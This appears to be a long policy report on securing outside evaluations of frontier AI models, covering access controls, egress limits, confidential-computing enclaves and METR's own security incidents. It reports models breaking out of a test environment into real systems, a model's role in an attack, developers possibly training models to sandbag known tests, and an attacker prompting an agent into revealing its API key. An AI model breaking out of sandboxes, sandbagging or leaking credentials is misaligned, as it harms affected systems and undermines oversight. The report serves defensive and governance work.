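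An independent party would have to verify a lab's stated security level before anyone could rely on it. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care. They proposed audits, in-person inspections and government penetration tests for high-risk developers, and expected security to remain uneven if the companies regulate themselves.

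### The controls, from inventory to revocation

The lab needs an inventory of its models, because it can't protect versions it has lost track of. *Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes listing every internal model, including those that will never be released: helpful-only versions, models built for internal workflows, models with extra cyber or biology skills, and "model organisms", which researchers train to misbehave so they can study the result. For each one, the lab would record what it can do, which systems it can reach, how it differs from the public version, and what would happen if somebody stole it. Evaluators often need the helpful-only version, which is among the most dangerous models on the list.

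The inventory should also cover the routes to each model and the safeguards on each route, because a list of models alone would not show where a safeguard is missing. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

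**Storage and copying.** The lab should keep the weights in as few places as possible. The speaker in *Security* said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, though he expected labs to confine them to data centres. Few people need to read the full weights, even if they use the model all day. RAND therefore recommends copy-resistant interfaces, which let a person or program use the weights but not copy them.

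Under the principle of **least privilege**, each person and program should have only the access that the current task requires, and should lose it when the task ends. The main purpose is to remove standing access, meaning permissions that stay active whether or not anyone is using them. The principle also applies between programs. If internal services trust any request from inside the network, an intruder who controls one service can send commands that the others will carry out.

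**Separate accounts.** Every outside researcher needs a named account with a hardware security key. With a shared login, the lab can't tell who did what or remove one person without locking out the others. For embedded evaluators, it is safer to start from an empty account and add permissions than to copy an employee's account, which would include every permission the employee has gathered over the years. At Anthropic, a copied account could easily show METR's team the architecture that it isn't allowed to see.

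Access should end automatically on the date in the agreement, since people forget to close accounts. The same date must apply to everything that works without the main login, such as API keys, remote sessions, scheduled jobs and building passes. If the evaluation runs late, someone should have to renew access deliberately.

Logs help only if someone reviews them in time. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact. Meanwhile, its models broke into real systems from an outside partner's test environment. The earliest break-in happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic began looking through the transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

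Logs of an outside evaluation contain the evaluator's unpublished tests, so the lab's security staff should keep the logs where the people who train the model cannot access them.

**Outbound traffic.** Machines that hold the weights should block all outgoing connections except those on an approved list. Where some data has to leave, a cap on the rate buys time, because the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. Moving W bytes at r bytes per second takes

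T = W / r.

If outbound data is capped at one megabyte per second, copying two terabytes of model weights takes 23 days. At a tenth of that rate, it takes almost eight months. The cap must apply to all channels together, or a thief could use several at once. It does little to protect ideas, because a ten-page description of a training method might be only 100 kilobytes, which would take a tenth of a second to send at one megabyte per second.

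The lab should practise revoking access before it has to. It should disable a test account with the same rights as a researcher's, then check every key, session and background job belonging to that account and measure how long the last one keeps working. Hurel and colleagues treat revocation as a core control for every type of evaluation, and consider access to computing infrastructure the hardest to detect and withdraw.

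### Who is responsible for each control

Hurel and colleagues assign each of their controls either to the developer or to both parties. They leave none to the evaluator alone.

| Risk | The lab | Both parties |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Protected hardware for the weights; environments that block exports; watermarked outputs | Access limited to the evaluation; session logs and their review; staff screening; safe storage and later destruction of data |
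| Reconstruction | Compartments; interfaces built for one task; need-to-know approval; review of query patterns | Non-compete clauses; ban on collecting outputs to train another model |
| Safety bypass | Sandboxed fine-tuning; limits on access to training components | Time-limited attack testing; coordinated disclosure of flaws |
| Weaponisation | Access tiers by clearance or scope | Vetting; a deadline in hours for reporting dangerous abilities; legal protection for good-faith research |
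| Accidental exposure | Data-loss prevention; secure handling environments | Training; a plan for unexpected discoveries; notice of incidents |
| Credentials | Multi-factor login; hardware keys; least privilege | Watching for unusual activity; security assessment of the evaluator before access; notice of breaches |
| Persistence | Automatic expiry | Regular access checks; departure checklists; search for dormant accounts |

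Nearly all the technical work falls to the lab, which runs the systems. The "both parties" column is less helpful because it includes work that only one party can do. It lists safe storage of transcripts, though only the evaluator can secure the copies on its own machines, and session logs, which only the lab can keep on its servers. An agreement needs to name an owner for every shared control, because if it only said "joint", each side could assume that the other was doing the work.

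The list also has no row for model manipulation, the danger behind the type of access that most worries Hurel and colleagues. A lab should limit researchers to a separate copy of the model. Before loading any weights into a product, it should also check the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, against the original's. If someone has altered even one number, the hashes won't match.

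### Anthropic's internal changes

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes Anthropic's recent security work. Most of that work began in early April, well before the company discovered the break-ins. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos had become an attractive target for well-resourced attackers, and staff were using autonomous agents on a scale that the existing access controls and monitoring could not handle.

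Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, and internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate. The company also retired old configurations and shared services, tightened the isolated environments where its workloads run, and extended monitoring of individual machines to detect unexpected behaviour as it happens.

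About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the break-ins, because they started in a partner's environment where somebody had left internet access open. But it admits that its security effort had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It has since given outside testers a set of practices to follow. The episode shows that a lab can secure its own network and still leave its evaluations exposed.

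### OpenAI's conditions for work on Astra

OpenAI set its conditions while GPT-6 Astra was still unreleased. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of the Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous abilities. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

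The company required isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, stronger protection and encryption of the weights, and more monitoring. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these conditions.

Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI specified that programs running model-written code need stronger isolation, and that no single compromised program or service should be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. The company also removed vulnerable shared services, cut standing privileges and began testing the boundaries with simulated attacks.

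Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes after worrying activity appears. If it flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, on-call staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

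Many Astra workloads were still on hold at that point, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. It confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September. This rating requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI had restarted its large training run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

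These conditions are more specific than the framework behind them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* had earlier criticised that framework as vague about security for internal models and pointed out that its rule for Critical models would miss any internal model that nobody had evaluated. OpenAI gave no RAND level in the three posts and named no outside party that had checked the new controls.

### Whether deep access should wait

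There is a serious case for delaying deep outside access until labs are more secure. If the SL3 estimate is right, a determined state could probably steal a frontier model already, and every additional account gives it another way to try. A lab can repeat a failed or postponed evaluation, but it can't recall stolen weights. Events in 2026 also give labs reason to distrust arrangements with outsiders. The Mythos Preview breach began with a contractor's access, and a partner's misconfigured test environment let Anthropic's models reach real systems.

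But the lab is usually running the model while it asks evaluators to wait. A second OpenAI model, alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has never publicly named that model and has since deactivated it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in August that it had a model more capable than Mythos 5, and The Next Web adds that the company has no plans to release it. If outside scrutiny came only shortly before release, neither model would have received any. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) advises OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before that use becomes widespread.

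Outside testers can also improve the security that labs are supposed to have in place before granting access. Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that the two government bodies had "materially improved the security of our systems". Companies tend to praise their partners, but CAISI also found working attacks on ChatGPT Agent, which supports the claim.

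The argument for waiting is strong for copies of the weights or permission to change them, but weak for queries and for measurements of the model's internals that the lab runs on its own servers, because these expose little beyond what the lab's own use already exposes. Waiting for SL5 would take years. A lab that considers an environment too insecure for a few outside researchers should also stop its employees from running the same model there. OpenAI came close to this rule in August when it paused its own work and moved safety research first. Under such a rule, delaying outside access would also delay the lab's own work, so the lab would have less reason to use security as an excuse.

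### Checklist

Before any outside access, including black-box access:

- The lab has listed every version of the model, every route to it and the safeguards on each route.
- The weights stay in the data centre, and no researcher's account can copy them.
- Each researcher has a named account with a hardware key and only the permissions that the agreement lists.
- Accounts, keys and background jobs expire automatically.
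- The lab's security staff review the logs during the evaluation and can stop a session.
- The system blocks outbound traffic unless somebody has approved the destination.
- The lab has recently timed how long it takes to cut off a test account completely.
- Every shared control has a named owner.

Before white-box access, in addition:

- An independent party has checked that the lab's defences against insiders meet SL3.
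- A penetration test that started from a researcher's account failed to reach the full weights or another team's systems.
- Measurements of the model's internals run on the lab's servers, with a cap on the total data that can leave.
- Researchers can change only a separate copy, which the lab deletes afterwards, and the lab checks the fingerprint of any weights it puts into a product.
- The lab has divided its training methods and research plans into compartments, and the researchers can open only those they need.
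- Staff on call must pause the work if they can't explain a serious alert within a fixed time.
- The lab's employees follow the same rules when they work with the same model.

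## Ways to deliver access without handing over the model

A lab can let outside researchers work with a model while keeping the weights in its data centre. It can answer their queries through an API, which it can extend to return measurements of the model's internals. It can bring the researchers into its offices or lend them its devices. It can also run their code beside the model in a protected environment that neither side can look into. These arrangements differ in what the researchers see of the model and what the lab sees of their work.

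| | Restricted API | Interface with internal signals | Lab premises or devices | Protected environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers can learn | How the model answers, and how it reasons if the lab returns the reasoning | Also what chosen parts of the network compute | How the lab trains, uses and monitors the model | Whatever the approved code measures |
| What the lab can observe | Every prompt and answer | Also which internals the researchers examine | Nearly everything, including files opened and questions asked | The code it approves and the amount of output, but not the test questions |
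| What can leak | Dangerous answers; material for training a copy | Also details of the architecture and some information about the weights | Anything a person can remember | Whatever passes the output check; anything exposed by a flaw in the hardware or software |
| Main cost | Computing power | Engineering work and a slower model | Skilled people's time | Legal work and code review |

### A restricted API

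An API is the cheapest choice because the lab already runs one for its customers. The lab loads the unreleased model on a server, issues a key to each researcher, and decides which functions they can call and how often. A researcher's program sends a prompt, and the server runs the model and returns the answer. If the lab enables the right functions, an API can provide all the model access in Charnock and colleagues' AL1, including the helpful-only version and the raw chain of thought.

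Encryption protects the prompt only until it reaches the lab's server, which has to decrypt it to run the model on it. The lab can therefore see every test question.

The researchers also have to trust the lab about which model is answering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an auditor could detect changes by the developer by analysing the model's responses over time. A simple way to do this would be to send the same few hundred prompts every morning. This could reveal a swap during the evaluation, but it couldn't show that the model was the right one on the first day.

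### An interface that returns internal signals

With a richer interface, a researcher can send a prompt and a request such as "return the activations of layer 60 at the last word". The server checks the request against a list of permitted signals and attaches a hook, a small piece of code that copies the activations as the layer produces them. The server then returns the activations with the answer. The same interface can let a researcher add a chosen pattern to the activations and see how the answer changes. The researcher never logs in to the machine that holds the weights.

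Tools for this kind of access already work on very large models with public weights. *vLLM-Lens*, a post about an open-source tool from UK AISI, reports that a full evaluation took four and a half minutes on Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, and two minutes on a model with 27 billion. The tool reads and edits only the residual stream, the running record that each layer reads from and adds to, so it supports a fairly small share of the methods researchers use. A lab that runs its models on its own software would have to build equivalent hooks into it.

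The form of the returned data can reveal details of the model's architecture. A researcher who receives activations from every layer can count the layers and measure their width, and labs may consider even the size of the weights highly sensitive. A lab can hide some of this by multiplying each set of activations by a secret random matrix that reduces it to fewer numbers. The distances between examples stay roughly the same, so a probe trained on the reduced data should still work, though less accurately, but researchers could no longer trace a signal to a particular part of the network.

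### Work on the lab's premises or devices

An outsider can't learn through either kind of interface why an engineer dismissed an alert from the monitoring system. They need to read the records and talk to the engineer. Most outside evaluations have not included access to a developer's live systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), although on-site evaluations are common in other fields, such as nuclear power.

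The lab vets the visiting researchers, gives each an account and usually a laptop, and grants access to the files and meetings listed in the agreement. Someone at the lab reviews any notes or results before the researchers take them away. Lending a laptop for use at home saves travel, but the lab can no longer see who else is looking at the screen.

This arrangement gives the evaluators the least privacy. A lab-managed laptop can record every file they open and every draft they write, including criticism of the lab. If they keep notes on their own machines instead, they take the lab's secrets with them when they leave.

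It also takes the most time from skilled people. Apollo Research's placement of six people at OpenAI for four months amounts to two years of one person's work. An evaluator with a small staff can't do that at several labs for every new model.

### A protected environment for the researchers' code

A normal server can encrypt data on its disks and during transfer, but it has to decrypt the data in memory to use it, and whoever controls the server can read it there. Confidential computing prevents this with an enclave, an area of the processor and its memory that the hardware keeps encrypted even from the machine's owner. Companies are already considering the technique for commercial use, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes how to build a service that uses it to protect customers' prompts, the model's weights or both.

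An enclave also has to prove which program it is running. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how this proof, called attestation, works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a private signing key. As the enclave starts, it calculates a hash of each layer of software, and the chip signs the list of hashes. An outsider checks the signature, compares the hashes with the expected ones, and sends data only if they match. A matching hash shows that the software is the expected version, but not that it is harmless. Someone the outsider trusts therefore has to read the source code, build the program from it, and check that its hash matches.

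For an evaluation, the enclave has to protect the lab and the evaluator from each other as well as from the owner of the machine. The procedure that Trask and colleagues describe uses PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined:

1. The two sides agree on a test, and one of them rents the enclave. This gives it no special power except to switch the enclave off.
2. Each side asks for the signed hashes and checks them.
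3. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the test to develop against.
4. The lab uploads its weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator uploads its questions and scoring code.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts of its own, and a program confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
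6. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever side they agreed on.

OpenMined ran an early test of enclave-based access in 2024 with UK AISI and Anthropic, using the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the evaluation took under two hours once everything was in the enclave. The test showed that two organisations could jointly approve each computation, but neither had confidential material at risk.

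Google DeepMind announced the first trial with real secrets in August 2026, in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on a single NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with questions no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve set of the AILuminate safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in a local context.

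Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge gaps in the trial. The model depended on proprietary code that was too hard to replace, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it or confirm that all the hidden parts used approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because the build requires private signing keys.

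A third gap is that AVERI had to trust one part of Google to keep its questions from another. An enclave protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer don't collude against them. In this trial, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, and its own service signed and checked the attestation. This arrangement is better than sending Google the questions in plain text, but it offers much less protection than "double-blind" suggests. The evaluator would be much better protected if it rented the enclave from a competing cloud company and had an independent party verify the attestation.

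The trial was also an easy case because its model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, is small and was already on sale, and the evaluators examined its answers but not its internals. Trask and colleagues expect frontier models to need clusters of many linked machines, and they name such clusters as the next step.

Trask and colleagues found that the time people spent on legal agreements and code review slowed the work more than the hardware did. *INTCC* (2026) describes how enclaves also make exploratory research awkward. An investigator who finds something odd wants to stop the program, look around and try something else, but standard production setups disable debugging tools because they can change what runs after the attestation or expose the data. In PySyft, both sides have to approve new code before it runs, which suits a fixed list of questions much better than an open-ended search.

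Encryption slows a model only slightly when it runs normally. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from a Stanford group, reports a delay of under 1% for a model with 32 billion parameters and long inputs. *OpenPcc* (2026) tested a fuller system on a model a quarter of that size, and its checks added a single-digit percentage on top of the hardware's own delay. Neither result is strong evidence for how much encryption would slow a frontier model spread over many chips. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave hosting, searched for earlier public measurements and found one paper on linked chips of the H100's generation and none on the next generation.

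### Reading a model's internals inside an enclave

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, combines an enclave with an interface that returns internal signals. The combination is meant for questions that researchers can't reliably answer from a model's outputs, such as whether the model is suppressing an ability or still holds hazardous knowledge its developer tried to remove.

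The design has three parts. Confidential computing protects the weights and the evaluator's code while they run together in an enclave. A standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives that code analytical signals but not the raw weights. A controlled output channel, which the paper calls a "governed egress pipeline", restricts what leaves. A standard interface would be useful even without the enclave, because an evaluator could write one set of tools and use it at every lab.

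The paper sets out a formal threat model and claims that the design bounds the risk of extraction, which is weaker than claiming that nothing can leak. The bound holds only if the hardware resists the attacker, the attested software has no serious flaw, the permitted signals reveal little about the weights even when combined, and whoever approves the output is not helping the attacker. The paper offers three ways to divide trust between the parties, partly so that more labs will agree to take part.

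Nobody has reported testing the full design on a closed frontier model. The paper calls the confidential-computing layer "production-ready" but says that developers still have to build the instrumentation layer and test it in practice, and it proposes a small pilot facility. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* was more cautious a year earlier. It estimated that secure evaluations in enclaves were one to four years away, and warned that it was unclear how well current chips would resist attack and that new ones might be needed. Both judgements may be right, since hardware that adequately protects customers' chats may not stop a state from stealing model weights.

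The closest practical test used a similar architecture from Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how the roughly 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.1 ran in an enclave across eight chips while vLLM-Lens read its activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, which supplied the platform and has an interest in the result. The test showed that the method works at this scale, but it didn't put a valuable secret at risk because GLM-5.1's weights are public.

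Encryption made the model 33% to 38% slower in this test, compared with 5% to 7% in ordinary use. Normally a chip records the long series of instructions for producing a token and replays it with a single command. vLLM-Lens turns replays off because the hooks don't run during them, so the processor has to send each instruction to the chip separately through an encrypted link.

Those percentages understate the full slowdown because they compare two runs with replays off. In McCann-Sayles and Verma's timings, a standard run without encryption took 0.445 seconds. With vLLM-Lens it took 1.567 seconds, and adding encryption raised that to 2.168 seconds, almost five times the original. Most of the delay comes from vLLM-Lens and would also occur on an unprotected server. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that turning replays off only for the layers under study would recover some of the lost time.

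The idea has developed quickly since Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued for remote access to model internals in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. They compared remote with on-site work, listed the threats, and discussed enclaves and reduced bandwidth as defences, but questioned whether these would work at scale. The ICML paper combines such measures in one architecture and adds a standard interface, so that the lab can control both the kind and the amount of data that leaves. The GLM-5.1 test removes some of the doubt about scale. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still reports a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what is in use.

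### What an egress limit can stop

The output channel needs a limit on how much data may leave, and a hypothetical model shows how hard it is to choose one. Suppose the model has a trillion parameters at one byte each. Its weights take up 1 terabyte, so with a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, a thief would need

1,000 GB ÷ 1 GB per day = 1,000 days.

Now suppose the model has 100 layers, each 16,384 numbers wide, and stores each activation in 2 bytes. Recording every layer produces

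100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 3.3 MB per token.

A text of 1,000 tokens produces 3.3 gigabytes of activations, more than three times the daily limit. Raising the limit to 100 gigabytes would allow about 30 such texts a day, but someone could then steal the weights in ten days.

Researchers can get much further under the same limit if they export less about each token.

| What leaves the system | Size per token | Tokens per day at 1 GB |
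|---|---|---|
| Activations from all 100 layers | 3.3 MB | 305 |
| Activations from one layer | 33 KB | 30,500 |
| One layer, shortened to 256 numbers | 512 bytes | 2 million |
| One score from a probe | 2 bytes | 500 million |
| The answer as plain text | about 5 bytes | 200 million |

The best approach is usually to run the analysis where the data is stored. The researchers' code trains a probe inside the protected environment and exports only the probe's scores, so the lab can set a much lower limit on outgoing data. At 1 megabyte a day, removing the weights would take more than 2,700 years. However, researchers who receive only scores will miss anything they didn't think to measure. They could first export full activations for a few hundred tokens, use those to decide what to look for, and then run the large study inside the environment.

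These times assume that the thief copies the weights as they are. Compressing them to half a byte per parameter would halve the time.

Activations can reveal weights, too. If one step in the network multiplies its input x by a square matrix W to give an output y, every recorded pair supplies a set of equations,

y = Wx,

and 16,384 independent pairs are enough to solve for the whole matrix. Those pairs take up 1.07 gigabytes, just over a day's allowance. The matrix would contain less than 0.03% of the model's parameters, and rounding and the network's other operations would make a real attack harder. It would be a slow way to steal a model, but a lab shouldn't assume that activations are safe to release in any quantity.

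An egress limit does very little to prevent distillation, because distillation requires only the model's answers, and text files are small. In this example, 1 gigabyte a day is enough for 200,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, or six million in a month. A model trained on them wouldn't be identical to the original, but it could learn much of what the original does, especially if the answers include the chain of thought.

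To prevent distillation, where someone trains a copy on the model's answers, a lab has to limit queries instead of bytes, which can get in the way of honest research. A tester who tries each of 500 prompts 3,000 times, to catch answers that the model gives one time in a thousand, sends 1.5 million queries, which looks a lot like distillation. It would be better to limit the number of different prompts, since thousands of answers to the same question are useful for finding rare behaviour but add little to the training of a copy.

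### Keeping test questions from the lab

Evaluators also have secrets to protect, mainly their test questions. If questions end up in a model's training data, its later scores will be too high, even if the leak was accidental. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer who knew the tasks could also deliberately train a model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) concludes that current methods don't protect either side's privacy well enough, and that evaluators get the weaker protection.

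The usual safeguard is zero data retention, also called zero logging. The lab promises not to store prompts and answers once the server has processed them. This prevents the most likely accident, an old log ending up in a training set. But the lab's server still reads every question, and the evaluator can't check that the lab has deleted it. An error report or a safety filter that saves suspicious prompts could keep a copy, and a filter is most likely to save questions about weapons.

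Zero data retention also conflicts with security. If someone stole an evaluator's key and used it to get dangerous answers from a helpful-only model, the lab would have no record of what the thief had learned. Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins by reviewing evaluation transcripts, which it could not have done if it had deleted them. For a dangerous model, it makes more sense to keep encrypted logs for a fixed period and give the decryption key to a third party, who releases it only after an incident. But the lab's security staff could then no longer watch sessions as they happen.

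An automated reviewer could do some of that monitoring. *Auditor in a box*, an online post, discusses putting a trusted language model inside a secure environment to do the job of a human intermediary. The model could read the prompts and alert the lab only to suspected misuse. It would need a description of what the evaluation covers, or a legitimate test of biology knowledge would keep triggering false alarms.

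An enclave protects the questions better because, if the attestation is sound, the lab never receives them in readable form. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) warns that an observer may still be able to infer what a model is processing from the time it takes to produce each token. Releasing all the answers together at the end would hide most of that timing.

Who reads the model's answers affects both sides' secrets. In the general scheme that Trask and colleagues propose, the evaluator receives only overall scores, which leaves almost nothing to train a copy on. In the trial with Gemini, AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers. This let them catch scoring mistakes, but with a stronger model it would have given them material for distillation that Google could not inspect. Enforcing a question limit inside the enclave would reduce that risk without revealing the questions.

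The lab and the researchers can also hand everything to an organisation they both trust. *TRUCE* (2024) described this option alongside enclaves. It requires no special hardware, but the lab would have to give its weights to the organisation, and few labs are likely to do that with an unreleased model.

Evaluators who have only API access can still protect part of their test. They should treat every question they send as known to the lab and keep a reserve of equally difficult ones for later models. If a later model does much better on the old questions than on the reserved ones, the old ones have probably leaked. With 400 questions in each set and scores around 70%, a gap of seven percentage points would be hard to explain by chance.

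## What the researchers must secure on their side

Any form of access gives researchers something worth stealing. Even those who only query a model through an API hold an access key, transcripts of the model's answers, and often the knowledge that the model exists. The lab can limit what it gives researchers, but they have to protect their own laptops, cloud accounts and conversations.

### What labs expect before they grant access

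*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of leading AI developers, sets out what those developers expect of outside assessors. Assessors should follow strict data-handling rules, keep to confidentiality agreements and control who can see what they learn. They must demonstrate this "security readiness" before they receive privileged access. The Forum also wants security assurances from them, particularly when a developer gives them a model with fewer safeguards than the public version.

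The Forum describes its members' practices but does not set a standard. It names no certificate or security level that would be enough to qualify an evaluator, so each lab decides for itself which evaluators are ready. An evaluator that works with four labs may have to meet four different sets of requirements.

METR is the best case to study because it has described both its controls and two attacks on its systems. It described the controls in February 2026, just before the attacks.

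### METR's confidentiality rules

METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. The levels cover its funding, policy work and relationships with labs as well as its access to unreleased models. At the most restricted level, only the researchers working on an evaluation may know which lab built the model, what it can do and when the evaluation takes place. METR shares its own methods and test tasks more widely among its staff.

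The level appears as a prefix on Slack channels and documents, so nobody has to remember it. Staff can't share a document outside METR unless somebody has explicitly marked it for sharing.

Every unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call its developer the "playful-panda lab". This habit makes them less likely to name the model or developer by accident when a stranger is listening.

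METR also keeps its projects separate from one another. Only the people evaluating a model can send it prompts or read its answers, and they work in a private copy of METR's evaluation code that their colleagues can't open. A similar barrier applied to METR's March test of Anthropic's monitoring system. Anthropic received the full report, while METR gave a redacted version to only some of its own staff (METR, 2026). These barriers also keep colleagues from checking the evidence or learning much from it.

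METR's policy also lists easy ways to leak a secret by accident. A calendar entry may appear on the screen outside a meeting room, or people may overhear a conversation through a thin wall. Staff might bet on a prediction market about something they know from work. If staff truthfully deny having access to a model whenever they don't have it, a refusal to comment shows that they do. New employees practise answering questions about access in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

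### Logins, devices and monitoring

METR's central login accepts only FIDO2, a standard in which a hardware key or a trusted device proves the user's identity with a cryptographic signature. The signature works only on the real website, so a fake login page can't collect anything an attacker could reuse. Most services also reject logins from devices that METR hasn't approved.

To query an unreleased model, a researcher has to log in to a private network, which is the only route to the internal servers. A proxy, which passes requests on to the model, then checks each request for a valid token. The evaluation platform shows the resulting transcripts only to people with permission to see that model's output.

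METR's computers install updates automatically and run only approved programs. Staff must use a separate browser profile with approved extensions, and certain sensitive files can be decrypted only on authorised machines. Most platforms send their logs to a central monitoring system, which checks them for signs of a stolen account or unusual access to data. If nobody resolves an alert within 12 hours, the system escalates it. That may be soon enough for an odd login, but too slow for a stolen key that still works, because a thief can do a lot with it in that time.

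METR also checks the backgrounds of new employees, reviews permissions periodically and commissions security tests or audits at least once a year.

### What SOC 2 Type I certification shows

These measures contributed to METR's SOC 2 Type I certification. SOC 2 is an American accounting framework for examining how an organisation protects data entrusted to it. An independent accounting firm reviews the organisation's controls and gives its opinion in a report, although companies usually call the result a certificate.

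For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls are suitably designed and in place on a particular date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

A Type I report is therefore reasonable evidence that an evaluator has written rules and set up the systems it describes, but not that staff followed the rules the next month. The auditor doesn't try to break in as a skilled attacker would, and SOC 2 has no equivalent of RAND's security levels. The evaluator also defines which systems the audit covers, and a server that an employee rents privately would normally fall outside it. A lab should read the full report to see what the auditor examined, and ask for a Type II report if the evaluator will hold sensitive keys for long.

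### Four categories of data and credentials

In its account of the attacks, METR (2026) sorts credentials and data into four categories of increasing sensitivity, a simpler scheme than its six confidentiality levels.

| Category | Data | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published | Results and transcripts that METR has released | – |
| 2. Generic model access | Unpublished results and answers from public models | Keys to public models |
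| 3. Sensitive model access | Results and answers from private models, or with hidden chain of thought | Keys to unreleased models, hidden chain of thought, or models without production safeguards |
| 4. Highly sensitive information | Architectures, training processes, release dates, internal incidents | – |

METR keeps the last two categories behind information barriers and lets researchers work more freely with the first two.

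A public model moves from category 2 to category 3 once the lab turns off its safeguards. METR doesn't explain this choice, but a stolen key or leaked transcript could then give outsiders help with cyberattacks or biological weapons that the lab refuses to its customers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that labs should likewise apply stronger security to any internal version that poses more risk than the leading public model.

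Special settings don't always make a model more sensitive. METR leaves a public model in category 2 if the lab has merely agreed not to retain the prompts, because the model's behaviour is the same. Models that a government restricts belong in category 3.

The categories don't show how much sensitive information an evaluator holds in total. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR received non-public information from four companies. Each company can judge whether METR's security is good enough for its own secrets, but an attacker would consider the combined value of all four companies' secrets.

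### March 2026: a stolen key to public models

In March a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher had deliberately made the server reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. The app was "vibe-coded" (mostly written by an AI), and a flaw silently switched the login off, so for several days anyone could use the server.

METR suspects that the attacker searched public lists of new websites for names that suggested AI agents. Once inside, the attacker prompted an agent to reveal its API key and added a separate login for later visits. Over three weeks, the attacker used the stolen key to consume about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

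Several things made this hard for METR to notice. Its evaluations routinely use large numbers of tokens, and tests of unreleased models produce so many false error messages that staff had become used to them. Its usage dashboard didn't show everyone which requests had hit the developer's limits. METR wasn't paying, so it received no bill, and the developer offered no way to cap spending on such a key.

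Keeping the categories separate limited the harm. The researcher had no access to sensitive data or credentials, and the key gave access only to public models. A key to an unreleased model could have been disastrous. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, $600,000 would buy 60 billion tokens, or 60 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, which is ample for distillation.

The controls on devices and logins did little to protect the key because it was on a machine that METR didn't manage. Approved-program lists and monitoring systems can't protect a credential that an employee has copied to a private server.

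When METR realised what had happened, it revoked all of the researcher's access and replaced every credential on the server. It copied the server and the laptop for investigation before wiping the laptop, and it alerted the AI company. Its security consultant, Calif, checked the findings and made its own assessment. METR has since tightened its rules on putting credentials on outside machines, introduced a security review for apps that researchers publish, added spending alerts where it can, and reduced false alarms.

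### May 2026: sensitive transcripts in the wrong database

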